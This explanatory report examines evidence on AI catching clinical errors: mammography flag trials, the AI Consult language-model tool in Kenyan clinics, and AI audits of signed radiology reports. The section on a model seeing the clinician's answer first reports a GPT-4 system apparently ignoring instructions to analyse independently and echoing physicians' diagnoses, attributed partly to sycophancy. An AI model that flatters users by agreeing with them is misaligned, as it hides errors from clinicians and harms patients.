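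In ASSURE, the first radiologist sees the AI's marks before giving an opinion, whereas in PRAIM the alert came afterwards. Some obvious misses never reach the specialist, because the radiologist has already corrected them after seeing the marks. The scans the specialist does review include ones where the radiologist saw the mark and was not persuaded.

The ASCO Post's *Large AI Breast Cancer Screening Trial Increases Detection Rate by 20%* reports that radiologists using the AI system found 5.6 cancers per 1,000 women on 208,891 scans, up from 4.6 on 370,692 earlier scans without it. The recall rate rose from 10.6% to 11.1%, and the share of recalled women who had cancer rose from 4.4% to 5%. Ng, Louis and colleagues found that detection rose by about a fifth both in women with dense breasts, whose tumours are harder to see on a mammogram, and in other women.

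These figures don't separate the effect of the specialist's review from that of the AI marks, because both were introduced at the same time. Of the rise in detection from 4.6 to 5.6 per 1,000, the marks could have contributed 0.8 and the review 0.2, or the marks 0.2 and the review 0.8. For a clinic that already has AI marks and is deciding whether to pay for specialists' reviews, the reviews would find four times as many extra cancers in the second case as in the first. The increase in recalls could also have come from either stage.

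The before-and-after design adds a second uncertainty. The earlier scans date from September 2021 to May 2022 and the later ones from August to December 2022. The result also reflects anything else that changed between those periods, such as which radiologists were working, how many women were having their first mammogram and how many had put off screening during the pandemic. A difference of one cancer per 1,000 is small enough for such changes to matter. The large number of scans reduces random error but not this kind of bias.

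A study could isolate the effect of the review by recording the first radiologist's decision, then counting the women recalled only because of the review and how many of them had cancer. Alternatively, it could give every radiologist the marks but send only a random half of the flagged scans to a specialist.

The study also has strong commercial ties to DeepHealth, which makes the software and which Imaging Technology News' *Study Shows Effectiveness of Novel AI-Powered Breast Cancer Detection Workflow* (2025) describes as a wholly owned subsidiary of the outpatient imaging provider RadNet. RadNet's chief science officer is a co-author, and Allegretto's *AI-driven workflow delivers equitable breast cancer care* says Edgar Wakelin of DeepHealth reported the results. The design did avoid one obvious bias, because the sites gave all patients the AI reading at no extra charge and so did not limit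 the AI group to women willing to pay for it.

### Hungary and Scotland: a flag after two people have read the scan

An earlier study in Hungary, *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023), did count the flagged cases separately. It added AI to double reading at a screening provider's four sites. The two readers and the usual arbitrator worked without AI. If the outcome was "no recall" but the AI had marked the scan positive, an additional arbitrator reviewed it with the suspicious areas outlined, so any cancer found at this step was one the ordinary process had missed.

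The provider began with a pilot and extended it to all four sites in 2021. In the extended pilot, the AI flagged 1,024 of 9,112 scans. Three experienced radiologists reviewed every flagged scan, and one of them made the final decision. They recalled 22 women, of whom 13 had cancer. Some of these women had already heard that their mammogram was clear, because the provider sent out the double-reading results before the additional review. When the system went into routine use in July 2022, women received their results only after the review.

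The provider also raised the threshold for routine use, to reduce flags, and had one radiologist review each of them. Over seven months the AI flagged 1,186 of 15,953 scans, and the reviewers recalled 48 women and found 11 cancers. Ng, Oberije and colleagues conclude that the pilot's benefits carried over into daily practice. But detection rose by only 0.7 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.4 in the pilot, and 23% of the additional recalls found cancer, compared with 59%. The higher threshold may explain some of the fall in detection, but not the smaller share of recalls that found cancer, because scans flagged by a stricter AI should be more suspicious. Reviewing alone may have made the radiologists more cautious, though with only 11 cancers in routine use and 13 in the pilot, chance also plays a part. Several of the paper's authors worked for Kheiron, which made the software.

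GEMINI tested a later version of the same software in the Scottish region of Grampian in 2023, also after double reading. The flags described in the previous section came from screening 10,889 women and led to 11 cancer diagnoses. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that a panel of two or three senior readers decided what to do about each flag. The panel was told to recall women for subtle changes as well as obvious ones, but it dismissed 96% of the flags. In over half of these dismissals, earlier mammograms showed that the area had not changed. The AI did not compare scans with earlier ones, so software that does could probably avoid many of these flags.

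Four of the 11 cancers were in women whom arbitrators in the ordinary process had already considered for recall and decided not to recall. The flag led the panel to reverse those decisions, so a flag at the end of the process can catch an arbitrator's mistake as well as a cancer that both readers overlooked.

The software can flag only the scans it reads. Of the 17,421 women who attended screening during the study, 4,992 had scans that never reached the AI because an old programming error ended sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity. The AI also rejected 1,260 examinations that fell outside its permitted uses. The gain of one extra cancer found per 1,000 women applies only to women whose scans the AI read, so the gain across a whole screening service would be smaller.

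Used alone, the extra review increased human readings by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. The GEMINI team therefore calculated what would happen if the AI also replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader agreed not to recall. Detection would still be 10.4% higher than with double reading, and recalls would be slightly lower. Human readings would fall by 31% if one person reviewed each flag, or by 19% if three did. But only the flags were used in live screening, and the reduction in readings was simulated. A first reader who knows that no colleague will read the scan might behave differently.

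Staff from Kheiron and DeepHealth are among GEMINI's authors, and Annie Ng is an author of the Hungarian, Scottish and US studies. The studies are therefore less independent of one another than their locations suggest. GEMINI had more safeguards than the others because researchers from the health service and the University of Aberdeen did the analysis in a secure workspace that the company could not access.

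### What an extra cancer costs

Three of the studies report how many flagged scans someone reviewed and what came of them.

| Study | Who decided about the flag | Scans reviewed | Women recalled | Cancers found | Reviews per cancer | Recalls per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | The same radiologist, then a consensus conference | 2,233 | 541 | 204 | 11 | 2.7 |
| Hungary, extended pilot | One radiologist, after three had reviewed the scan | 1,024 | 22 | 13 | 79 | 1.7 |
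| Hungary, routine use | One additional arbitrator | 1,186 | 48 | 11 | 108 | 4.4 |
| GEMINI | A panel of two or three senior readers | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 122 | 5.0 |

ASSURE's overall figures work out to about five extra recalls for each extra cancer found, but they reflect the combined effect of the marks and the review.

PRAIM's low number of reviews doesn't show that it is best to send the alert back to the same radiologist. Vara's safety net selected 1.5% of scans, whereas the AI in GEMINI called 14.6% positive. A stricter threshold would have brought the others closer to PRAIM. In a simulation for the period of routine use in Hungary, a stricter threshold cut the flags from 1,186 to 457 and lost one of the 11 cancers, leaving 46 reviews for each cancer found. Missed cancers were also easier to find in PRAIM because its alerts appeared after a single reading, when more of them remained,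 and its total may include cancers that the other radiologist had already marked. In Hungary and Scotland, the whole double-reading process had missed every cancer counted in the table.

Even the most labor-intensive arrangement took little time. If every review in GEMINI took the longest time in its recorded range, the panel spent about 18 hours on all the flags, or 1 hour 40 minutes per cancer. With three people on the panel, that is at most five hours of specialists' work per cancer. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on a safety-net scan, compared with 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert.

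Recalls matter more to women than flags do, and the reviewers kept most of the AI's false alarms from leading to a recall. In GEMINI, they recalled 55 of the 1,345 women flagged, and 20% of those recalled had cancer, close to the centre's usual 21.9%. In routine use in Hungary, the figure was 23%, compared with 19% for ordinary recalls. A woman recalled after a flag was therefore about as likely to have cancer as any other recalled woman, although over 99% of the flags in both studies were false alarms.

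Nobody has compared different people's decisions on the same flags, so it is unclear who should make them. The radiologist who first read the scan can decide fastest because it is already open, but may be inclined to defend the opposite opinion they have just given. A colleague has no earlier opinion to defend but needs time set aside. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined six comparisons of screening with and without AI, and found that recalls rose in some and fell in others. It attributes the difference to the threshold and the way each programme settles disagreements, rather than to the algorithm.

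The interval cancer rate would be a better measure of the benefit than the detection rate, which can also rise because screening finds DCIS that would never have caused harm. None of these studies has reported interval cancer rates. The randomised MASAI trial found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which was enough to show that the AI arrangement was no worse than double reading, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow PRAIM's women for two to three years, including those whose radiologists rejected an alert. If many women in this last group develop cancer in the marked area, the radiologists were dismissing too many correct alerts.

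## Can a language model catch errors during a consultation?

A language model can catch errors while the patient is still in the room, but nobody has yet shown that patients recover better as a result. Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, read and write text, so they can check a clinician's notes on almost any complaint. The largest tests so far took place at Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship, and often has no senior colleague to ask.

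### How AI Consult works

Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs inside the clinics' electronic record system. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that a check starts whenever the clinical officer finishes typing in one of five fields and clicks elsewhere. The fields are the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. The record system sends everything typed so far, without the patient's name or other identifiers, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also sends standing instructions that summarise Kenyan guidelines and Penda's procedures and give examples of problems that deserve each level of alert. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average.

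| Colour | Meaning | What appears | What the clinical officer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell | Nothing, though a click opens the advice |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up window | Read and acknowledge it before going on |

Even after a red alert, the officer can leave the plan as it is. If the officer changes it, the model checks the new version.

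OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whose blood test showed a low haemoglobin level and unusually small red cells, both signs of anaemia. The officer had recorded only tonsillitis, but added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses after AI Consult flagged this. An alert can also prompt the officer to examine the patient again. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate led Njeri to listen to his heart and hear a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

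Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. An earlier version ran only when the officer pressed a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda also had to adjust the alert levels, because red alerts at first appeared for gaps in the patient's history that few of its officers would have filled.

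Software that flags disagreements on a scan analyses the scan itself, but GPT-4o, the model behind AI Consult, receives only what the officer has typed. It critiques the officer's work with the officer's diagnosis included in its input, and does not produce a separate diagnosis for comparison.

### Fewer errors in the notes

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits. The two groups in the paper add up to 39,579, and OpenAI gives a different size for one of them, so the mismatch probably comes from two swapped digits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

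After a one-month introduction, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. This amounts to one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that the physicians found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and a treatment error in about 57%. UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary on the study, suggests that these high baseline error rates and the unusual way of measuring errors may have inflated the benefit.

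The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of physicians scored between 0.22 and 0.29. Random disagreement like this tends to hide a real difference, so it is unlikely to have created the benefit. The physicians also saw only the notes, which is a bigger problem. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without. An officer who gave the same examination but recorded more of it could appear to have made fewer errors.

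AI Consult did little until Penda pushed officers to use it. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda also tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. For officers without the tool, the software ran silently so that Penda could count the alerts they would have seen. In the first month, the share was similar in both groups, at 35% to 40%. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues at each clinic to coach the others, and it told officers how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

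The 13% reduction therefore reflects both the software and the coaching, so a clinic that installs only the software should expect a smaller reduction. The median visit was also longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

### Two deaths and the alerts behind them

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients whose officers had AI Consult. Each group had one death. The patient who died in the group without the tool was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The software was running silently and had produced several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs, but nobody could see them.

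The patient in the other group was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult produced red alerts advising the officer to give oxygen and reassess the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the officer saw them. Early in the first month, alerts did not always appear on the screen, and Penda did not yet record whether officers had acknowledged them. Korom and colleagues judge both deaths potentially preventable. The model identified the danger both times, so a more accurate model would not have helped either patient unless its warning reached the officer.

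They also report that the tool's advice caused no harm in any of the 12 cases. But staff file reports only when they notice a problem. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians systematically reviewed the records of 1,469 visits from 2024, when Penda was using the earlier version. The model gave actively harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 visits, a risk in the officer's first version was completely gone from the final notes. Officers changed nothing in 62% of all visits, so it is worrying that more than half of the harmful recommendations still reached the final notes.

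OpenAI supplied the model for the 2025 study, advised on the tool's development and paid for the research. It also selected the physicians who rated the notes, and its staff helped to analyse the results and write the paper. Most of the other authors worked for Penda. The random assignment and blinded ratings limit how far these interests could have influenced the result. The analysis code is public, but the patient data are not.

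### The randomised trial

A trial with more independent oversight followed within days. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and described the trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the research.

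The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or specialist care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and family physicians who did not know each patient's group decided whether each reported event counted.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

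The adjustment reverses the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another contributed 90 with it and 585 without. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw percentages depend partly on which clinic patients attended. Michigan Public reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures", which is the adjusted estimate, but the actual number of failures was slightly higher with the tool.

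The notes improved again. Family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they rated the recorded diagnosis as appropriate were 74% higher with the tool. The odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. A University of Birmingham press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, cites these ratings as evidence of better decisions. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in the particular decisions they examined. Officers with and without the tool did about equally well at prescribing antibiotics to patients with fever, diagnosing high blood pressure and recognising malnutrition in children. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed modest gains.

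Officers also left much of the advice unused. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed 20% of the alerts fully and 57% partly, and ignored the rest. The physicians thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28% of cases. Unlike the 2025 study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

### What a 14-day outcome can detect

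Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Halving the failure rate is a large effect to expect from advice that officers are free to ignore. A fall from 2% to 1.5% would still be worthwhile for a tool that costs four US cents per patient. The trial has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting that smaller fall, according to a rough calculation using its own assumptions about how similar patients of the same officer are. An 80% chance would require about 32,000 patients.

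Serious events are rarer still. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it died or were hospitalized. The paper estimates that a trial would need over 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in such events. Bilal Mateen, a co-author at the health nonprofit PATH, told Michigan Public it would need about 139,000.

Better decisions can easily produce an effect too small for this trial to detect. Suppose AI Consult prevents a diagnostic error in one of every 18 visits, as in the 2025 study, or about 55 per 1,000. Most patients in primary care have infections, and many recover whatever the clinician does. If one in 20 of the prevented errors would have led to treatment failure within 14 days, the tool would prevent about 3 failures per 1,000 patients, but the trial was designed to detect a reduction of 10 per 1,000.

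Two weeks is also too short to see some of the benefits. A patient whose high blood pressure goes unnoticed will usually feel no worse after 14 days, and a child with untreated anaemia may not either. Patients' own reports can even make worse care look better. In the 2025 study, patients whom the raters thought had been given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they got the medicine they wanted.

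A less encouraging explanation is that the notes improved more than the care did. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined patients and drafted care plans, then revised them after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patients, and later rated both versions of each plan without knowing which was which. Other physicians, at a university, rated some of the plans from the written notes alone.

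The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. The university physicians preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. After the feedback, the health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have been negative but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they did not detect significantly more disease. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

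These results are a reason to be cautious about every rating based on notes, including those in both Kenyan studies, but they do not show that AI Consult fails. The Nigerian health workers have different training, and they would normally refer many of these patients to a physician. More importantly, they received feedback after the examination, when they could only rewrite the plan. AI Consult gives feedback during the visit, so an officer can still take a missing temperature or, like Njeri, pick up a stethoscope. A future trial could combine the two designs by having a physician re-examine a random sample of patients seen with AI Consult.

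### When the model sees the clinician's answer first

A model can check notes for gaps and contradictions without an independent opinion. For example, whatever the officer's diagnosis, it can flag an abnormal blood test that nobody has acted on. Independence matters when the model is judging whether the diagnosis is right.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested two ways of getting a second opinion from a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw the model's analysis before writing their own. The other wrote their answers first, then pasted them into the system with the case. The model was supposed to analyse the case independently, list where it agreed and disagreed with the physician, and criticise each diagnosis. The physician could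 then revise the answers.

Physicians scored 85% on average when the AI's analysis came first and 82% when it came second, a difference that could be due to chance. Before seeing the analysis, the second group averaged 75%, which is the score without AI. AI alone averaged 87%; the paper's 90% figure is the median, rounded up from 89.5%. After physicians in the second group saw the analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases and rose in 36%.

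The model was instructed to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's answers. After reading the transcripts, the researchers suspected that it was not doing so, and they compared a sample of 29 cases from each group. When the AI went second, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases. Lists that the model produced without seeing any physician's answers contained all three of a physician's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time.

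The sample covers only two of the six cases, and the researchers planned the comparison after seeing the transcripts, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. A simple explanation is that a language model generates its answer from all the text it receives, including text it has been told to ignore. Everett and colleagues also point to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which models can acquire in training because people rate agreeable answers more highly.

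In an invented example, a physician diagnoses 80 of 100 cases correctly, an independent model is right 90% of the time, and the two never make the same mistake. The model offers the correct diagnosis in 18 of the 20 cases the physician gets wrong. The two agree in 72 cases, and the physician is right in all of them. If the model is instead given the physician's answer first and repeats it half the time, it offers the correct diagnosis in only 9 of those 20 cases. Agreement rises to 86 cases, but the shared diagnosis is wrong in 10 of them.

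The second model looks better to its user because it agrees more often, but it catches half as many errors, and its agreement is weaker evidence that the clinician is right. Like the errors that radiologists and imaging software share, this anchoring makes the AI least useful on the cases the clinician gets wrong. An anchored opinion can still help. Everett's physicians improved even when the AI went second, perhaps because the model listed five diagnoses to their three and so usually had something to add.

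If the AI answers first, the physician's opinion can't influence it, but the physician may be swayed by its answer. To keep both opinions independent, the system can send the model only the facts of the case and hide its answer until the physician has committed to a diagnosis. A separate request can then compare the two. Because the model doesn't receive the physician's opinion before answering, this works even if the model would ignore an instruction to disregard it.

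AI Consult could do something similar by asking for the model's diagnosis after the officer enters the history and test results but before the officer enters a diagnosis. The model's diagnosis still wouldn't be fully independent of the officer's, because clinicians tend to ask about and write down what fits the illness they already suspect. When Abaluck and colleagues gave their model the physician's record of the symptoms instead of the health worker's, its feedback improved but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

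## Can AI audit diagnoses after they have been signed?

AI can find missed diagnoses in reports that radiologists have already signed, and hospitals have corrected reports and contacted patients as a result. The amount of human review varies widely, from fewer than two flagged scans for each confirmed miss in one programme to about 150 in another.

### From mismatch to corrected report

An AI audit compares each scan with its signed report. An image model scores the scan for certain findings, and a language program extracts the findings the radiologist mentioned. If a finding scores above the threshold but the report doesn't mention it, the scan goes to a reviewer, usually another radiologist. When the reviewer confirms a miss, the department adds a correction (an addendum) to the report and calls the patient's care team. The radiologist who missed the finding should also get feedback.

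Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, tested such a system on 25,104 chest X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre in the Netherlands. The software, made by Oxipit, could flag only findings that might need action, such as a lung nodule, a collapsed lung or a misplaced tube. It found mismatches in 5,289 cases. A radiologist employed by Oxipit dismissed all but 47, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of those. One was a nodule in a woman with ovarian cancer whose X-ray the original radiologist had reported as normal. A CT scan showed that the cancer had spread to her lung.

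Oxipit's radiologist took about three seconds per case and less than five hours in total, or under nine minutes for each confirmed miss. But nobody rechecked the 5,242 dismissed cases, and in three seconds, without the patient's earlier scans, the radiologist could easily have overlooked a faint nodule, so the flagged X-rays may contain more than 35 misses.

The language step also causes many false flags. *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* (Bhatia, Morlese and colleagues, 2023) audited chest scans at an English hospital trust. Of 109 flags for lung nodules, 65 appeared because the program did not recognise the radiologist's wording, such as "lesion" or "metastases". Ten of the 109 were real misses. Without the 65 language errors, reviewers would have checked about 4 flags per missed nodule instead of 11.

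Newer language models may reduce unnecessary human review. In *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a language model to look for errors in the text of 1,000 radiology reports. Checking in three passes cut the number of reports that needed human review from 192 to 88 without finding fewer errors. The study did not compare the reports with the scans, but an audit of diagnoses could use repeated checks in the same way.

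### Random peer review

Audits without AI usually rely on sampling. The most common US programme is RADPEER, run by the American College of Radiology, in which a radiologist reading a patient's new scan also grades a colleague's report on the previous one. At Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts, according to Radiology Today, reviewers scored every radiologist on two random cases a day.

That is about 500 reports a year for each radiologist. The audit confirmed one relevant miss for every 717 of the Dutch X-rays, so a random sample of 500 reports might contain none. But random sampling gives every report the same chance of review, including those where software would find nothing, so in principle it can estimate a department's overall error rate.

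The estimated error rate depends heavily on how reviewers work. Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review* reports criticism that RADPEER reviewers are not blinded and often disagree. The American Medical Foundation's *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (2013) found significant errors in 3% to 4% of studies, up to ten times the rate in RADPEER. The foundation conducts external reviews, so it has an interest in this result. But *Integration of Peer Review in PACS Results in a Marked Increase* also suggests that colleagues under-report errors. When a hospital built peer review into its image-viewing software and removed the original radiologist's name, reviewers reported many more discrepancies.

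Re-reading every scan avoids the sampling problem but takes far more time. In Järlevi and colleagues' Stockholm study of head scans, specialists re-read every scan and caught 16 of the 24 bleeds that the on-call radiologists had missed. An audit with Aidoc's software could have caught 17 of the 24 with at most 56 reviews, if the reviewer recognised every correct flag.

### Why some audits need so many reviews

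Three other programmes show how much the workload can vary. Ridley's *AI speeds up peer review by flagging potential missed reads* describes an audit led by Sarah Thomas of Duke University. It covered a month of CT scans for lung clots, all read remotely by radiologists. These scans also show part of the liver, and the software looked there for suspicious lesions that the reports did not mention.

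*Cross-Check QA* (2023) covers two and a half years of urgent CT scans in one health system. Radiologists could see Aidoc's results for bleeding in the skull, clots in the lungs and fractures of the neck. An automatic email alerted a quality team when the AI result was positive, the report was negative and the radiologist had never opened the AI result.

The fourth programme used LiON, software that looks for liver cancer on CT scans. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested it in 10,333 patients (*Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis*, 2026). According to its registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2025), the trial took place at Shengjing Hospital in Shenyang, China. One radiologist reported each scan and a senior colleague checked the report, both without AI. Another senior radiologist then reviewed any disagreement between the report and LiON, and took difficult cases to a panel.

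| Audit | Scans or patients | Flags reviewed | Confirmed misses | Reviews per miss | Misses per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Topff and colleagues | 25,104 | 5,289 | 35 | 151 | 1.4 |
| Liver lesions, Ridley | 2,573 | 136 | 13 | 10 | 5.1 |
| Urgent CT scans, *Cross-Check QA* | 111,674 | 46 | 26 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| LiON, Zhang and colleagues | 10,333 | Not stated in the trial summary | 51 | Unknown | 4.9 |

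The threshold accounts for part of the difference. The chest X-ray software flagged 21% of scans, while the liver software flagged 5%. In *Implementation of an artificial intelligence based double read system*, a first pass over 4,900 CT studies produced 450 possible discrepancies. After the team adjusted the thresholds of the image and language programs, 104 cases remained for final review, and 50 contained a lung nodule that the report did not mention.

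The number of reviews needed to find one missed case also depends on the disease, even with the same software and reviewers. Bhatia and colleagues' audit needed about 2 reviews for each missed case of emphysema or enlarged aorta, 9 for each missed lung clot and 18 for each missed rib fracture. All 33 of its flags for a collapsed lung were wrong. Radiologists also miss more when they are looking for something else. In *Clinical Implementation of a Combined Artificial Intelligence and Natural Language Processing* (2023), an audit for lung nodules on emergency CT scans led to 50 reviews and 34 addenda. Most of the missed nodules were on scans of the abdomen and pelvis, which include only the bottom of the lungs.

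In Cross-Check QA, the AI marked 12,412 scans as positive, but only 46 met all three conditions for review. The audit leaves out scans that a radiologist called negative after opening the AI result. The AI result in these cases is usually a false alarm, so leaving them out avoids many useless reviews, but it also means the audit misses every case in which the radiologist saw a correct AI result and wrongly rejected it. The audit's ratio of reviews to misses is low partly because it ignores these errors, so a department that chose its audit on this ratio alone could end up with the one that finds the fewest errors.

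The number of reviews per miss also depends on what counts as a miss. Topff and colleagues counted only findings that could change the patient's care and outcome. Bhatia and colleagues confirmed 63 unreported findings but considered none of them clinically significant, so they might have had no misses under Topff's definition. In the double-read study, only 7 of the 50 unreported nodules were likely to be significant, and counting only those raises the ratio from 2 reviews per miss to 15. In *Worthwhile or Not*, software found 63 possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery) that the original reports on routine brain scans did not mention. Specialists considered 14 of them certain, 15 likely and 34 unlikely.

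LiON's results are impressive because two radiologists had already checked every report. Fifteen of the 51 overlooked lesions were malignant, or about one cancer for every 690 patients. The hospital amended 37 reports and referred 22 cases to a team of specialists. But the senior radiologist may have reviewed 100 disagreements or 2,000, and a hospital would need that number to plan staffing.

### Errors that the audit leaves out

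An AI audit, like a disagreement flag, can't catch a finding that both the AI and the radiologist missed. Few studies re-read many of the scans that both called negative. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, which covered about 5,000 CT scans, re-read only 2.2% of the negative ones because a full review would have taken too much of the specialists' time.

The software in the Dutch study could not analyse X-rays taken at the bedside, which often come from the sickest patients, so the audit left them out. It also could not flag a report that described a nodule but wrongly called it harmless, because the report mentioned the nodule. Topff and colleagues cite estimates that 60% to 80% of radiology errors are failures to notice a finding. Most of the rest are errors of judgement like the one about the nodule, and an audit that only checks whether the report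 mentions a finding will miss them.

Most of these audits also miss the radiologist's false alarms, because they review only scans that the AI marked positive and the radiologist reported as negative. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* reviewed disagreements in both directions across 3,316 CT scans of patients with suspected lung clots. Radiologists had missed 60 clots and reported 9 that were not there. An audit of only the AI-positive disagreements would have found the 60 missed clots but none of the 9 false alarms, each of which could have put a patient on blood thinners unnecessarily.

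The AI missed 23 clots that the radiologists had correctly reported. Finding the 9 false alarms therefore meant reviewing 32 more scans, or fewer than four for each false alarm. Lung clots were common in this group (22% of patients), and the AI was very accurate. With a less accurate AI, reviewers would have to check many more correct reports to find each false alarm.

A two-way audit can also hide the source of each finding from the reviewers. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* describes a company study of 237,905 scans. Radiologists reviewed a random subset of the cases in which the AI's draft, the original report or both contained a finding, without knowing which of them contained it. This removes the temptation to side with a colleague or against the software. The company, which has a commercial interest in the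 result, says its models would have raised the number of confirmed findings by about 40% on average.

### Comparing one radiologist with another

Audit results seem to offer a ready-made measure of each radiologist's skill. According to Ridley, Thomas's team suggested using them for individual and group performance metrics, which could show who needs teaching and in what. One attraction is that the software's score doesn't depend on who wrote the report.

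However, the patients differ between radiologists. Suppose two radiologists each miss 10% of diseased cases. One reads emergency scans, of which 10% show the disease, and the other reads outpatient scans, of which 2% do. Per 1,000 scans, the first misses 10 cases and the second misses 2, so the first looks five times worse despite being equally skilled. Dividing each radiologist's misses by their number of diseased patients would correct for this, but not for differences in how hard the disease is to see.

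The software's accuracy can also vary between settings. Russo's *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* describes a test at Northwell Health, a US hospital network, where software ran silently on 3,856 scans of the brain's blood vessels. It flagged 101 suspected aneurysms that the reports did not mention, and specialists confirmed 55. Among inpatients, 18 were real and 7 were false alarms, but among outpatients only 4 were real and the false alarms outnumbered them. Two equally good radiologists, one reading inpatient scans and the other outpatient scans, would therefore receive different numbers of flags and have different shares of them confirmed.

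Small numbers make comparisons between individual radiologists even less reliable. At the rate in the Dutch study, a radiologist who reads 2,000 chest X-rays a year would have about 3 confirmed misses. By chance alone, about one in 16 equally skilled radiologists would have none, and about as many would have six or more. A manager looking at one year's results could easily praise the first group and investigate the second.

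Unconfirmed flags are an even poorer basis for comparing radiologists. In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026), a language model checked the text of 638 reports for inconsistencies. It flagged 4.8% of one radiologist's reports and 27.5% of another's. The study included at least 14 radiologists, so the average was at most 46 reports each. Most flags were for mismatches within or between the findings and the summary, which may reflect writing style as much as diagnostic skill.

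### Learning or discipline

Many departments have moved from scoring radiologists to peer learning, in which colleagues discuss errors without grading the person who made them. Radiology Today reports that Permanente, an early adopter, has a monthly one-hour conference and an online module, both of which count towards radiologists' continuing education. *Telemedicine-based system for quality management and peer review in radiology*, which describes a network of city outpatient hospitals, also concludes that errors found in review should be used to educate radiologists instead of punishing them.

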